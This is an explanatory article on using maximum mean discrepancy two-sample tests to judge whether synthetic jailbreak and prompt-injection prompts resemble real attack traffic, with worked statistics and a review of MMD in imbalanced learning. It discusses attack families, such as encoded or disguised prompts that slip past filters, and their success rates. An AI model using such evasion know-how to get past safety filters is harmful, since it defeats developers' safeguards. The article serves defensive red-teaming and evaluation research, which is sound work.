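# Can kernel two-sample tests show that synthetic attack prompts match real attacks on AI systems?

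## What would it mean for synthetic attack prompts to match real ones?

Red-teaming is the practice of attacking an AI system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Most of the systems are large language models, which reply to a text called a prompt, and most of the attacks are themselves prompts. A jailbreak is an attack meant to get a model past the restrictions its developer trained into it. A prompt injection is an instruction planted in the text a model processes, sometimes inside a web page or an email, to turn the model away from the task its developer set. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes red-teaming as a pillar of AI risk assessment and notes that current practice combines manual and automated attacks.

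Manual red-teaming needs skilled people, long planning and a lot of time, and it can still miss whole kinds of attack, according to *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026). So developers have language models write thousands of attack prompts, or they generate prompts from templates. These prompts, and those written by hired testers, are synthetic because no real attacker sent them. Developers use them to test models and to train filters, which are usually smaller models that block prompts that look like attacks. Anthropic's researchers trained the filters in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) on synthetic prompts that they had varied to improve diversity and coverage. Developers also use synthetic prompts for privacy, because a generated prompt exposes no customer's conversation. *Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and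 RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) lists privacy as a motive alongside coverage and adaptability.

Real attack prompts are much harder to come by. In *Fence*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) built a prompt-injection filter for a search engine over financial reports at JPMorgan Chase. They took 500 harmless queries from internal logs and generated 500 attacks for training. For the final test, which used only real queries, they had 114 unsafe ones. Public collections of conversations are of limited help. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (2025) reports that inspected samples from two hacking events and from a site where people shared their ChatGPT conversations were mostly general questions or people trying out the system. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, knows of no large public corpus of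 real adversarial traffic.

Grosse and Ebert (2025) surveyed 906 British adults who used chatbots at least weekly in 2024 for *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*. About a quarter had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had refused to give, often out of curiosity or for fun. A log of real attacks therefore probably contains both idle experiments and attempted fraud, in proportions that an outsider cannot know.

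A developer with many synthetic prompts and few real ones would like some assurance that the two resemble each other. The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance between two distributions that can be estimated from samples, might provide it. Before judging whether it does, it helps to know some statistical terms and why the developer needs the prompts to be similar.

### A company with 500 logged attacks

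Suppose a company runs a customer-service chatbot. Over six months, its staff have found 500 attack prompts in the logs, and its engineers have generated 5,000 synthetic ones. The company compares the synthetic prompts with the 500 real ones, which are its reference sample.

A distribution assigns a probability to every prompt that might turn up. The company's attack traffic, meaning everything that real attackers send to the chatbot over a stated period, has one distribution, and the generator has another. The company can observe neither directly. What it has is a sample from each, a finite batch of prompts. A claim that synthetic prompts match real ones is a claim about the two distributions, since even two samples from the same source would hardly ever contain the same sentences. (It also takes for granted that the 500 logged attacks are a fair sample of the traffic, which is doubtful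 if the staff found only the clumsy ones.)

To compare the prompts numerically, the company first turns each one into an embedding, a vector of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts it treats as similar lie close together. A statistical test is easier to explain with a single feature, such as the share of prompts that disguise their request by encoding it. Suppose that 50 of the 500 logged attacks (10%) and 700 of the 5,000 synthetic prompts (14%) do this.

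The null hypothesis, which the test tries to reject, is that the true share is the same in both distributions and the four-point gap is an accident of sampling. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the null hypothesis is true, which is about 0.013 for these counts. The company chooses a significance level beforehand, commonly 0.05, and rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below it. The significance level is also the rate of false alarms, so a test at the 0.05 level still rejects about one time in twenty when the distributions are identical. People often misread a p-value of 0.013 as a 1.3% chance that the distributions agree.

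Power is the probability that a test rejects the null hypothesis when a particular alternative is true. If the true shares of encoded prompts were 10% and 14%, this test would reject about 72% of the time. If they were 10% and 12%, it would reject about a quarter of the time. The company would then most likely see a p-value above 0.05 and might conclude that the prompts match, even though its generator overproduces encoded prompts by a fifth. These figures also assume that every prompt is an independent draw. If attackers resend near-copies of one prompt, the 500 prompts provide less information than 500 independent ones would.

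The null hypothesis of a two-sample test is that both samples come from the same distribution, not just that they match on one share. Whether the company needs to test this depends on what it plans to do with its 5,000 prompts.

### What the prompts are for

Companies like to quote the attack success rate, which is the share of attack prompts that obtain the harmful output they seek. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats this rate as an estimate of the probability that an attack succeeds when its goal comes from a specified distribution of goals. Without a specified distribution, the rate doesn't estimate any particular quantity.

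The mix of attacks matters because some work better than others. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) analyses a red-teaming challenge in which the most successful family of jailbreaks, labelled data poisoning, succeeded in 17.2% of dialogues, and encoded or disguised prompts succeeded in 9.4%. A batch with 80% encoded or disguised prompts and 20% data poisoning would have an overall success rate of 11.0%. If the proportions were reversed, the rate would be 15.6%, with the same model and the same prompts within each family. To estimate how often its attackers succeed, the company needs synthetic prompts in the same proportions as real attacks, or it needs to know the real proportions so that it can reweight the results.

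Synthetic attack prompts can be realistically worded and still fail to match real ones if they contain the wrong proportions of each kind of attack. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took a uniform sample of real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased OpenAI model write the next reply in each, and counted the misbehaviour. They compared this with an existing test set of hard prompts, which had made earlier models fail. Among kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency later changed by at least half, the uniform sample predicted the direction of change 92% of the time, and the hard prompts 54%. Real users had typed the hard prompts too, and only the selection was unrepresentative. Using older conversations also seems to make the predictions less accurate. When public conversations from 2023 and 2024 replaced recent ones,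 the typical error in the predicted rates grew from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. These results concern all ChatGPT traffic, of which attacks are a small part, so they apply to attack prompts only by analogy.

To train a filter, however, the company wants coverage, because the filter has to recognise rare attacks as well as common ones. Akhi (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, trained a filter on synthetic prompts, and it scored 100% on a random tenth of the same prompts. When Akhi left three attack types out of training but included them in the test, accuracy fell to 75.5%, not far above the 66.0% from calling every prompt an attack. The filter caught only 18.2% of the disguised prompts, a type absent from its training data. Adding 24 examples of two missing types to the training data raised accuracy on one part of the test from 66.7% to 96.5%.

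Matching the reference sample could reduce coverage of rare attacks. If a type of attack makes up 0.2% of the company's attack traffic, there is a 37% chance that none of the 500 logged attacks belongs to it. If none does, a generator that copied the log faithfully would omit that type. Including a few hundred examples of it would produce a better filter, but a sufficiently powerful two-sample test would then correctly detect that the generator's output differs from the log.

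Resemblance can still help in training. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained attack detectors on 18 collections of prompts and scored them by AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt. Scores were 8.0 to 16.5 points higher when the test prompts came from the same collections as the training prompts than when Fomin held out the whole collection. Detectors apparently learn the style of their sources as well as the features of an attack, so a filter trained on one generator's prompts may do worse on attackers who write differently. Lakara and colleagues revised their generator until a second model had trouble telling its output from real queries. The resulting prompt-injection filter reached an F1 score (a combined measure of missed attacks and false alarms, with 1 as the best) of 0.92 on real queries, against 0.86 without the revision.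 However, the real queries that guided the revision were all harmless, so the filter improved because the synthetic attacks sounded like the bank's users. The experiment did not establish whether they also sounded like the bank's attackers.

The company may also want to know the worst that could happen. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) says the purpose of its automated red-teaming is to find and patch exploits before anyone uses them in the wild. Such exploits are by definition absent from the log, so a prompt set that resembles the last six months of traffic is a poor place to look for them. Chouldechova and colleagues call this kind of red-teaming an "existence proof" because one success establishes the weakness, however rare the prompt is.

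Even a large representative sample can miss rare failures. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model can behave safely throughout a small test and still give away dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. Williams and colleagues concede that their own method has the same weakness, since a simulation of one million conversations will probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. An adversarial search that finds no failures is hard to interpret. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that a red team's failure to find risks does not imply that the risks are low, particularly when the team had limited access or resources.

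### Resemblance as one aim among several

Developers of automated red-teaming systems have begun to measure these aims separately. *Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) measures coverage, diversity and fidelity. Coverage is the share of harm categories in which a system finds enough distinct successful attacks within a fixed budget. This is narrower than the coverage a filter needs, because it counts kinds of harm but not ways of asking for it. Diversity is the number of separate topics among the successful attacks in a category. Fidelity is how close the generated prompts are to a target distribution, typically that of real user inputs.

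Coverage, diversity and fidelity can conflict under a fixed budget. Relying on a few very effective tricks increases coverage but reduces diversity, and pushing for novelty reduces fidelity by producing phrasing that no user would type. When Hu and colleagues steered their generator towards the language of real users, fidelity rose from 0.475 to 0.498, but the average attack success rate fell from 21.1% to 12.6% and the number of topics per category from 196 to 176. They recommend prioritising coverage for finding unknown risks, diversity for producing training data, and fidelity for estimating realistic violation rates under live traffic.

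It is unclear how firm the trade-off is. Hu and colleagues were able to improve all three measures together by training the generator further. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), the trained attackers that succeeded more often also tended to produce more varied successes, although the best of them were slightly less varied than a model without that training. Still, much recent work deliberately seeks attacks unlike those in past traffic. *AutoPI* (2026) makes diversity of technique an explicit objective and cites Google's red-teaming of Gemini 4, which rewards novel forms of manipulation.

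The fidelity score also uses a loose sense of "resemble". Hu and colleagues compute it by comparing the perplexity of real and generated prompts. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, in this case one they had tuned on conversations people shared from ChatGPT. A generator that repeated one predictable sentence could score very well, even though its prompts would be distributed nothing like those of real users. Few of the people who shared those conversations were attacking anything, either. Prompts from hired human testers may also differ from those of real users. In the interviews behind *Organization Matters* (2025), few red-teamers reported drawing on research about users when deciding which harms to look for.

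### Three claims that sound alike

Suppose the company now runs a two-sample test on its embeddings and gets a p-value of 0.30. It can correctly say that the test detected no difference between the synthetic prompts and the logged attacks. But it could probably say the same if it had logged only 20 attacks, because a test with little power seldom detects a difference.

The company might prefer to say that the two distributions differ by less than a stated margin. To do that, it must fix the margin in advance and run an equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as the margin.

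Its managers probably want a different assurance, that the 12% attack success rate measured on synthetic prompts, or the filter's rate of catching them, will hold for real attackers. Kaur's argument applies to this claim. A clean result on test prompts puts no upper limit on the rate of harm in deployment unless some assumption links the distribution of test prompts to that of real ones, because the harmful cases may be of a kind that is rare in the test set and common in real use.

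Each of these statements can be true while the others are false. With enough data, a test will detect a difference far smaller than any sensible margin. Two sets of prompts can lie within the margin even though the few prompts that differ are the attacks that succeed. Success rates can also match by chance between otherwise dissimilar sets of prompts.

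## How does a kernel two-sample test compare two sets of prompts?

The company's comparison of encoded prompts covered only one feature. A kernel two-sample test compares whole sets by scoring how similar each pair of prompts is. If both sets come from the same source, a real prompt should on average be about as similar to the synthetic prompts as to the other real ones.

Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012) developed the standard version of the test in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, using the maximum mean discrepancy as the statistic. The test is general, and embeddings make it usable on text. In *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) applied it to patent abstracts, and to images to test whether AI-generated art as a whole differs from human art.

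### From text to a p-value

The company first turns each of its 5,500 prompts into an embedding. It then applies a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two items, to every pair of embeddings. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2h²)

Here ‖a − b‖ is the distance between the two embeddings, and h is the bandwidth, the distance scale over which the similarity score falls. The score is 1 for identical embeddings, 0.61 for embeddings one bandwidth apart, and 0.01 for those three bandwidths apart.

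Next, the company computes the average similarity between pairs of logged attacks, between pairs of synthetic prompts, and between logged attacks and synthetic prompts. It estimates the squared MMD by adding the two within-group averages and subtracting twice the cross-group average.

This number means little by itself. As *Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) points out, multiplying a kernel by a constant multiplies the squared MMD by the same constant, so a larger value may reflect only a rescaled kernel. The company needs to know how large a value to expect if all the prompts came from one source. To find out, it shuffles the labels "real" and "synthetic" among the 5,500 prompts, always keeping 500 "real" labels, and recomputes the statistic after each of, say, 999 shuffles. To get the p-value, it counts the shuffles that gave a statistic at least as large as the true labelling did, adds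 one, and divides by 1,000. The added one counts the true labelling and prevents a p-value of zero.

### Three real prompts and three synthetic ones

Suppose the company had only three logged attacks and three synthetic prompts, and every pair of logged attacks had a similarity of 0.6, every pair of synthetic prompts 0.7, and every mixed pair 0.4. The estimate of the squared MMD would be 0.6 + 0.7 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.5.

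There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six prompts carry the label "real", so the company can try them all. The true labelling and its mirror image, in which the two groups swap labels, both give a statistic of 0.5 because the formula treats the groups alike. In the other 18 labellings, each group has two prompts of one kind and one of the other. The averages within the groups are then 0.467 and 0.500, the average across them is 0.511, and the statistic is about −0.06.

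The p-value is therefore 2/20, or 0.10. With three prompts on each side, a test at the 0.05 level can never reject, however well separated the two sets are. With four on each side there are 70 labellings, and the smallest possible p-value is 2/70, about 0.029. If the groups differ in size, swapping the two labels does not give another valid labelling, so three prompts against five allow 56 labellings and a smallest p-value of 1/56. For 500 prompts against 5,000 there are too many labellings to list, so the smallest possible p-value depends on the number of random shuffles and is 0.001 for 999 shuffles.

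Published p-values are often the lowest that the number of shuffles allows. *CondRelBench* (2026), a benchmark that mixes texts from several sources, compares embeddings of text from PubMed (a database of biomedical papers), Reddit and a generator. All three pairs have the same p-value, 0.002997, after correction for three comparisons. That is three times 1/1,001, the lowest value that 1,000 shuffles can give. Apparently no shuffle in any comparison produced a difference as large as the true labelling did. These p-values are good evidence that the three sources differ, but they don't show whether the synthetic text is closer to PubMed or to Reddit.

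### The distance behind the statistic

The name "maximum mean discrepancy" comes from a different definition of the same quantity. Take any function f that gives every prompt a score. Its average over the company's attack traffic may differ from its average over the generator's output. MMD is the largest difference that any permitted function achieves:

MMD = maximum, over all f with ‖f‖ ≤ 1, of E f(x) − E f(y)

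In this formula, x is a random prompt from the attack traffic, y is a random synthetic prompt, and E stands for the average over the distribution.

Without a restriction on f, it could score 1 on each of the 500 logged attacks and 0 on everything else, and the samples would look completely different even if they came from the same source. Gretton and colleagues need a class of functions rich enough to separate any two distributions, yet restricted enough for estimates from samples to converge quickly. They use the reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which contains weighted sums of copies of the kernel, each centred on some prompt, and the limits of such sums. The norm ‖f‖ measures the size of a function in this space. With a Gaussian kernel, a function that changes sharply between neighbouring embeddings has a large norm, so the condition ‖f‖ ≤ 1 leaves only fairly smooth functions.

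A whole distribution becomes a single function in this space, its mean embedding. (Despite the name, this is not the average of the prompts' embedding vectors.) For any prompt t, the mean embedding of the attack traffic gives the average similarity between t and a random real attack:

R(t) = E k(x, t)

The generator's mean embedding, S(t) = E k(y, t), does the same for synthetic prompts.

Mean embeddings connect the largest-gap definition with the three averages. The average of f over the attack traffic equals the inner product of f with R, and its average over the synthetic prompts equals the inner product of f with S. The gap is therefore the inner product of f with R − S. Among functions of norm at most one, this product is largest when f points in the same direction as R − S, and its value is then the length of R − S. So MMD is the distance between the two mean embeddings. Squaring that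 distance and multiplying out gives

MMD² = ‖R − S‖² = E k(x, x′) + E k(y, y′) − 2 E k(x, y)

where x′ is a second, independent real attack and y′ a second, independent synthetic prompt.

As an example of the formula with a crude kernel, let k be 1 if two prompts are both encoded or both unencoded, and 0 otherwise. If 10% of the attack traffic and 14% of the generator's output are encoded, the squared MMD is (0.10 − 0.14)² + (0.90 − 0.86)² = 0.0032. With this kernel, the squared MMD would be zero for any two distributions with equal shares of encoded prompts, however much they differed in other ways.

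### Where the two sets differ

The function that attains the maximum is called the witness function. It is proportional to R − S, so its value at a prompt is proportional to the prompt's average similarity to real attacks minus its average similarity to synthetic ones. It is positive where real attacks are more concentrated and negative where synthetic prompts are.

In the example with six prompts, each logged attack has an average similarity of 0.73 to the logged attacks, counting itself, and 0.40 to the synthetic prompts. The unscaled witness function at each logged attack is the difference, 0.33. Each synthetic prompt has an average similarity of 0.40 to the logged attacks and 0.80 to the synthetic prompts, again counting itself, so the function there is −0.40.

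Gretton and colleagues illustrate the witness function with two distributions on a line: a Gaussian bell curve and a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails. The two have the same mean and variance, so comparing those would find no difference. The witness function, which they estimated from 20,000 draws, is negative at the centre and in the tails, where the Laplace distribution has more mass, and positive in between.

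For the company, the witness function may be more useful than the p-value. Very negative values mark synthetic prompts of types that the generator overproduces, and very positive values mark logged attacks of types that it underproduces. An engineer can read a few dozen of each. But some prompts will have extreme values even if both samples come from the same source, so the ranking deserves little trust unless the test has rejected the null hypothesis. The function is also smooth, which limits what it can show. In *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026) consider MMD well suited to smooth differences but warn that it might miss subtle or localized ones. One example would be a cluster of near-identical attacks that makes up a tiny share of the log.

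### Two estimators of the same distance

The company must average over its samples instead of the full distributions, and decide whether to count each prompt's similarity to itself. The unbiased estimator leaves out these self-comparisons, and its average over many repeated samples equals the true squared MMD. This estimator gave 0.5 for the six prompts.

The biased estimator also compares each prompt with itself, which always scores 1 with a Gaussian kernel. In the same example, these self-comparisons raise the average score within the logged attacks from 0.6 to 0.73 and within the synthetic prompts from 0.7 to 0.8, so the estimate of the squared MMD rises from 0.5 to 0.73.

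This upward bias shrinks as the samples grow. If the two distributions are identical and two random prompts have an average similarity of 0.6, the biased estimate averages 0.27 with three prompts in each set and 0.0009 with 500 in one set and 5,000 in the other.

Statisticians use both estimators because each has a drawback that the other lacks. The unbiased estimate can be negative, as it was for the 18 mixed labellings, even though it estimates a squared distance. When the true value is zero, an estimate that varies can average zero only if it is sometimes negative. The biased estimate is never negative, because it is itself the squared distance between the mean embeddings of the two samples. It is also convenient in proofs. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) uses it because it belongs to the well-studied family of V-statistics and converges to the true value as the samples grow.

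The choice of estimator doesn't affect the p-value of a permutation test when the two groups are the same size. The sum of all pairwise similarities is the same under every labelling, so both estimators rank the labellings in the same order. When the groups differ in size, such as 500 prompts against 5,000, the rankings can differ slightly.

Ni and Huo (2024), in *A Uniform Concentration Inequality for Kernel-Based Two-Sample Statistics*, list another estimator for samples of equal size. It arbitrarily pairs real prompts with synthetic ones, one to one, and leaves out the similarity within each pair. Gretton and colleagues note that the result is almost identical to the unbiased estimate, and the pairing simplifies the theory.

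### Why shuffling the labels controls false alarms

The company gets its threshold from 999 shuffles rather than a printed table because the spread of the statistic under the null hypothesis depends on the distribution of the prompts, which the company doesn't know. Gretton and colleagues derived thresholds that hold for every distribution, but these are so high that the test would miss many real differences. With two groups of 500 prompts and a kernel that never exceeds 1, a test at the 0.05 level rejects the null hypothesis only if the biased estimate of the squared MMD reaches 0.048. If the distributions are identical and random prompts have an average similarity of 0.6, the expected estimate is 0.0016, about a thirtieth of that threshold.

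*A Kernel Two-Sample Test Invariant under Group Action* (2026) explains why shuffling the labels produces a threshold suited to the data. If both samples are independent draws from one distribution, the pooled prompts are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint probability. The labels then carry no information, so the statistic from the true labelling is as likely as any of the 999 from the shuffles to hold a given rank among the 1,000. The chance that it lands among the top 50 is at most 5%.

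The argument uses no approximation, so the false-alarm rate stays at or below the chosen level even for tiny samples. In the example with three prompts against three, the false-alarm rate and the power are both zero at the 0.05 level. The argument also holds for any embedding and any kernel, as long as they were chosen without using information about which of these prompts were real. Setting the bandwidth to the median distance between all the pooled prompts preserves the guarantee, because shuffling the labels doesn't change that distance. Tuning the kernel until it separates the two groups and then running the test on the same prompts would break it.

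A poor embedding or kernel reduces the test's power to detect real differences. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) applies a permutation test to a language model's replies to an original prompt and an altered one. The p-value is valid for any measure of similarity, but the test can detect only differences that appear in the similarity scores.

The test assumes exchangeability, which an attack log can easily violate. Suppose one persistent attacker sent 100 of the 500 logged prompts, all from a single template. Under the true labelling, these near-copies are all in one group and raise the average similarity among the logged attacks. Almost every shuffle scatters them across both groups, which makes the shuffled statistics too small for a fair comparison. The test would then reject too often, even if the generator drew its prompts from the right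 distribution. The company should remove near-copies from both sets before testing or treat each campaign as a single observation, though either choice slightly changes what the test compares.

### What a characteristic kernel guarantees

The permutation argument limits false alarms but doesn't ensure that the test can detect a difference. Ni and Huo give the extreme case of a kernel that scores every pair as zero, which makes the MMD zero for any two distributions. Gretton and colleagues give the less artificial example of a degree-two polynomial kernel, which cannot distinguish distributions with the same mean and variance, even if one has much heavier tails.

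With a characteristic kernel, the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Equivalently, no two different distributions share a mean embedding. Cribeiro-Ramallo, Kalinke and Szabó (2026), in *Minimax Lower Bounds of Kernel Discrepancy Estimation*, describe the mean embedding as "lossless" under mild conditions. The Gaussian kernel, which uses the squared distance between vectors, and the Laplace kernel, which uses the distance itself, are both characteristic for vectors of any fixed length. With either kernel, the test's power to detect any fixed difference between the distributions approaches 100% as both samples grow. This guarantee covers distributions of embeddings, so no kernel can separate two different prompts if the embedding model gives them the same vector.

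The theorem does not imply that the prompts match when the estimate is small. It concerns the true MMD between complete distributions, but the company has 500 draws from one of them. It also sets no lower limit on the MMD between distributions that differ, so the true value may be positive but far smaller than the sampling noise.

Gretton and colleagues prove that no two-sample test, whatever its kernel, can guarantee detecting a difference at a fixed sample size without assumptions about that difference. To apply their construction to prompts, suppose a generator holds a list of 250,000 prompts drawn from the company's attack traffic and replays random entries. Its distribution differs from that of the attack traffic because it can never produce a prompt outside the list. But 500 random entries have about a 61% chance of containing no repeats, in which case they are statistically the same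 as 500 fresh attacks and no test could tell them apart. A longer list makes the difference even harder to detect. The sample size the company needs therefore depends on which differences it wants to find.

### The cost of comparing every pair

The number of pairs grows with the square of the number of prompts. For 5,500 prompts there are about 15 million distinct pairs, and a full table of similarities takes up roughly a quarter of a gigabyte. An ordinary laptop can handle that, but the table for a million prompts would need about eight terabytes. The company computes the similarities once and only regroups them for each shuffle, which keeps the added work down.

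Gretton and colleagues offer a faster version that uses each prompt in only one comparison. Its computing time grows in proportion to the number of prompts, but the estimate is much noisier. The Nyström approximation loses less accuracy. Chatalic, Letizia and colleagues (2026), in *A Scalable Nyström-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations*, select a small set of landmarks from the pooled data and describe every item by its similarities to the landmarks. They correct these descriptions for overlap between landmarks, average them within each group, and measure the distance between the two averages. Each shuffle only requires averaging the same short descriptions again.

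In several of their experiments, the number of landmarks was the square root of the number of items. For the company, that would mean 74 landmarks and about 400,000 similarities instead of 15 million. On simulated data, the approximation had a false-alarm rate of 4.4% at a significance level of 5%. It had about the same power as the exact test where the samples were small enough to run both. The landmarks have to come from the pooled data, because selecting them separately from the real and synthetic items would make them depend on the labels and undermine the permutation argument.

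*A Martingale Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Chatterjee and Ramdas, 2025) removes the need for shuffles. Its test goes through the data in pairs, each with one real and one synthetic item. For each pair, it estimates the witness function from the earlier pairs only, then subtracts the function's value at the synthetic item from its value at the real one. If the distributions are identical, the expected difference is zero whatever the earlier pairs were, so the running total of the differences is a martingale. In large samples, the ratio of this total to an estimate of its spread approximately follows the standard normal distribution, so a test at the 0.05 level rejects when the ratio exceeds 1.645.

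The computation still grows with the square of the sample size, but the company would do it once instead of 1,000 times. In simulations, the test had slightly lower power than the permutation test. It also controls false alarms only approximately in finite samples, and the proofs don't cover a bandwidth chosen from the data, although the median distance caused no problems in the experiments. A bigger drawback for the company is that the test needs samples of equal size, so the company would have to discard 4,500 of its 5,000 synthetic prompts. With only 5,500 prompts in total, it can run the exact permutation test and keep them all.

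## What does MMD do in imbalanced learning, and does it carry over to attack prompts?

Researchers also use MMD to produce synthetic data, adjusting a generator until its output is close to real data. Some of them work on class imbalance, where one class is much rarer than another. In abalone19, a standard benchmark, only 31 of 4,174 shellfish belong to the minority class. A classifier that always predicts the majority class is right 99.3% of the time but identifies none of those 31.

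Oversampling adds minority examples to the training data until the classes balance, and the simplest way is to duplicate existing ones. SMOTE, the best-known alternative, picks a random minority example and one of its nearest minority-class neighbours, by default from the closest five, then places a new example at a random point on the line between them. Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2024) prove in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?* that, with this default, the new examples get closer to the originals as the minority sample grows, so SMOTE ends up nearly copying them.

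### Turning majority examples into minority ones

Cha and Kim (2025), in *Learning Majority-to-Minority Transformations with MMD and Triplet Loss for Imbalanced Classification*, start from the plentiful class instead. They train a neural network f that takes a majority example and alters it to resemble a minority one. Training minimises this loss:

loss = MMD²(f(majority), minority) + λ × triplet loss

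The first term is the biased estimate of the squared MMD, computed with a Gaussian kernel whose bandwidth is the median distance between data points. It is small only when the altered examples are similar to real minority examples but not too similar to one another, so the network cannot minimize it by turning every input into the same typical case.

MMD alone would spread the new examples in the same proportions as the minority class, and many of them might lie far from the decision boundary, where the classifier has the most trouble. The triplet loss pulls them towards it. It compares an altered example x̃ with a minority example x⁺ that has mostly majority neighbours, and with a majority example x⁻ from deep inside its own class:

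triplet loss = max(‖x̃ − x⁺‖² − ‖x̃ − x⁻‖² + α, 0)

The penalty disappears once x̃ is closer to x⁺ than to x⁻ by the margin α.

Cha and Kim evaluated the method on 29 datasets with between 9 and 577 minority examples. They compared it with no oversampling, duplication, SMOTE, three SMOTE variants and three neural generators. For each option, they trained a support vector machine (a standard classifier) on the resulting data and scored it on held-out real examples. They used AUC, the F1 score, the G-mean (which combines the shares of each class classified correctly) and the Matthews correlation between predicted and true labels. The table gives each option's average rank among the ten, where 1 is best.

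| Metric | Cha and Kim | Duplication | Borderline-SMOTE | No oversampling | p-value against duplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 2.87 | 3.70 | 4.97 | 6.33 | 0.009 |
| G-mean | 2.27 | 3.17 | 5.47 | 9.10 | 0.010 |
| F1 | 3.53 | 3.80 | 3.73 | 8.50 | 0.047 |
| Matthews correlation | 3.07 | 3.70 | 4.00 | 8.27 | 0.016 |

The p-values come from paired t-tests across the datasets. All four were below 0.001 for the comparison between the new method and no oversampling. Cha and Kim ran no t-tests against the other methods, although Borderline-SMOTE, a variant that concentrates on examples near the boundary, ranked above duplication on F1. Borderline-SMOTE's average F1 score over the 29 datasets is 0.426 and the new method's is 0.429, a gap that could easily be noise.

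Duplication achieved about three quarters of the new method's improvement. The average AUC is 0.841 without oversampling, 0.861 with duplication and 0.868 with the new method. The benefit of any oversampling may also depend on the classifier. Sakho and colleagues tried three other classifiers on 13 datasets and found that using no oversampling was competitive on most of them.

Cha and Kim also varied λ. Raising it from 0, where the method uses only MMD, to 0.01 increased the average G-mean from 0.754 to 0.765 and the AUC only from 0.888 to 0.889. At 0.1, the AUC fell to 0.882. Most of the method's performance therefore comes from MMD. These averages are higher than those in the main results, so they are best compared only with one another. Cha and Kim chose 0.01 using the same 29 datasets as in the main comparison, so the method's reported results are probably slightly too high.

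All of these scores measure classifier performance. Cha and Kim report no two-sample test between the altered examples and real minority ones. With enough data, the examples from their best setting would probably fail one, because the triplet loss is designed to move examples away from the minority distribution. That is reasonable when the aim is a better classifier. For the company, this means MMD's success in imbalanced learning isn't evidence that the synthetic examples match the real ones.

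### MMD as a training loss for text

Minimising MMD predates its use in imbalanced learning. In *Training generative neural networks via Maximum Mean Discrepancy optimization*, Dziugaite, Roy and Ghahramani (2015) describe a good generator as one whose samples a two-sample test fails to distinguish from real data. They trained image generators by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network to lower its loss. *Generative Moment Matching Networks* (2015) points out that this works because the MMD loss is differentiable whenever the kernel is, so a small change in a pixel produces a small, predictable change in the loss.

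Text is harder because a prompt can't change by a fraction of a word. One solution is to keep the texts unchanged and adjust how often each one appears. *Few-shot LLM Synthetic Data with Distribution Matching* (Ren, Jia et al., 2025) weights texts written by a language model so that the weighted set is closer to real texts, then resamples them by weight. On film reviews, a classifier was 92.5% accurate when trained only on real data, 92.9% with randomly chosen synthetic texts added, and 93.3% when the added texts were chosen by weight.

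However, texts closer to the real ones did not always make the classifier more accurate. On news articles, texts from a simple prompt were closer to the real ones than the weighted texts were (0.047 against 0.052 on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability mass must move to turn one distribution into another). The classifier was still more accurate with the weighted texts, at 94.8% against 94.0%. Ren and colleagues also simplified the loss to random linear projections of the embeddings. The simplified loss therefore compares only the average embedding of each set and could be zero for two sets that are spread out differently.

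Reinforcement learning offers another solution, since it needs only a score for each finished text. *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) rewards a language model for text whose features resemble those of a real text, and subtracts a penalty for resembling the model's other outputs. This reward is close to the witness function, which is high where real attacks are more concentrated than synthetic ones. *Sample What You Say* (2026) shows that, for a finite set of outcomes, training on an MMD-based reward follows the gradient of the squared MMD apart from a small bias. The company could therefore reward its generator for prompts that are more similar to the logged attacks than to the generator's other outputs.

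### When the reference sample is used twice

If the company trains its generator this way, a low MMD on the 500 logged attacks mainly shows that the training worked. To certify anything about the attack traffic, the company needs to test against attacks it didn't use to generate the synthetic prompts. Shuffling the labels gives a valid threshold only if the two samples are independent, and after tuning, the synthetic prompts depend on the logged attacks.

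Suppose the attack traffic contains 1,000 equally common types of attack, and a crude kernel scores two prompts 1 if they are of the same type and 0 otherwise. A log of 500 attacks will contain only about 394 of the types. If the company adjusts its generator until the MMD from the log is zero, the generator will produce each type exactly as often as it appears in the log, and will never produce the other 606 or so. A perfect generator, which produced all 1,000 types equally often, would score worse than the tuned one, with a squared MMD of about 0.002 from the log.

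If the company tested 5,000 prompts from the tuned generator against the same log, the p-value would be close to 1. Against 500 newly logged attacks instead, the test would almost certainly reject, because the generator's squared MMD from the attack traffic is about 0.002, more than ten times the typical spread of the shuffled values.

Dziugaite and colleagues prove that this kind of overfitting fades as the samples grow. Their bound limits, with high probability, how far the trained generator's true squared MMD exceeds the best achievable value. But for samples of 500 at 95% confidence, one term of the bound is already 1.03, and the squared MMD with a Gaussian kernel can never exceed 2. Reducing that term to 0.01 would take samples of about 5.3 million.

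The company can also tune its generator without training it. Suppose it tries 20 versions, none of which matches the real attacks, and a test on the log has 90% power against each. If the 20 results were independent, at least one version would pass 88% of the time. They are not quite independent, because they share the same real prompts, but choosing the version with the best p-value still fits the generator to the log.

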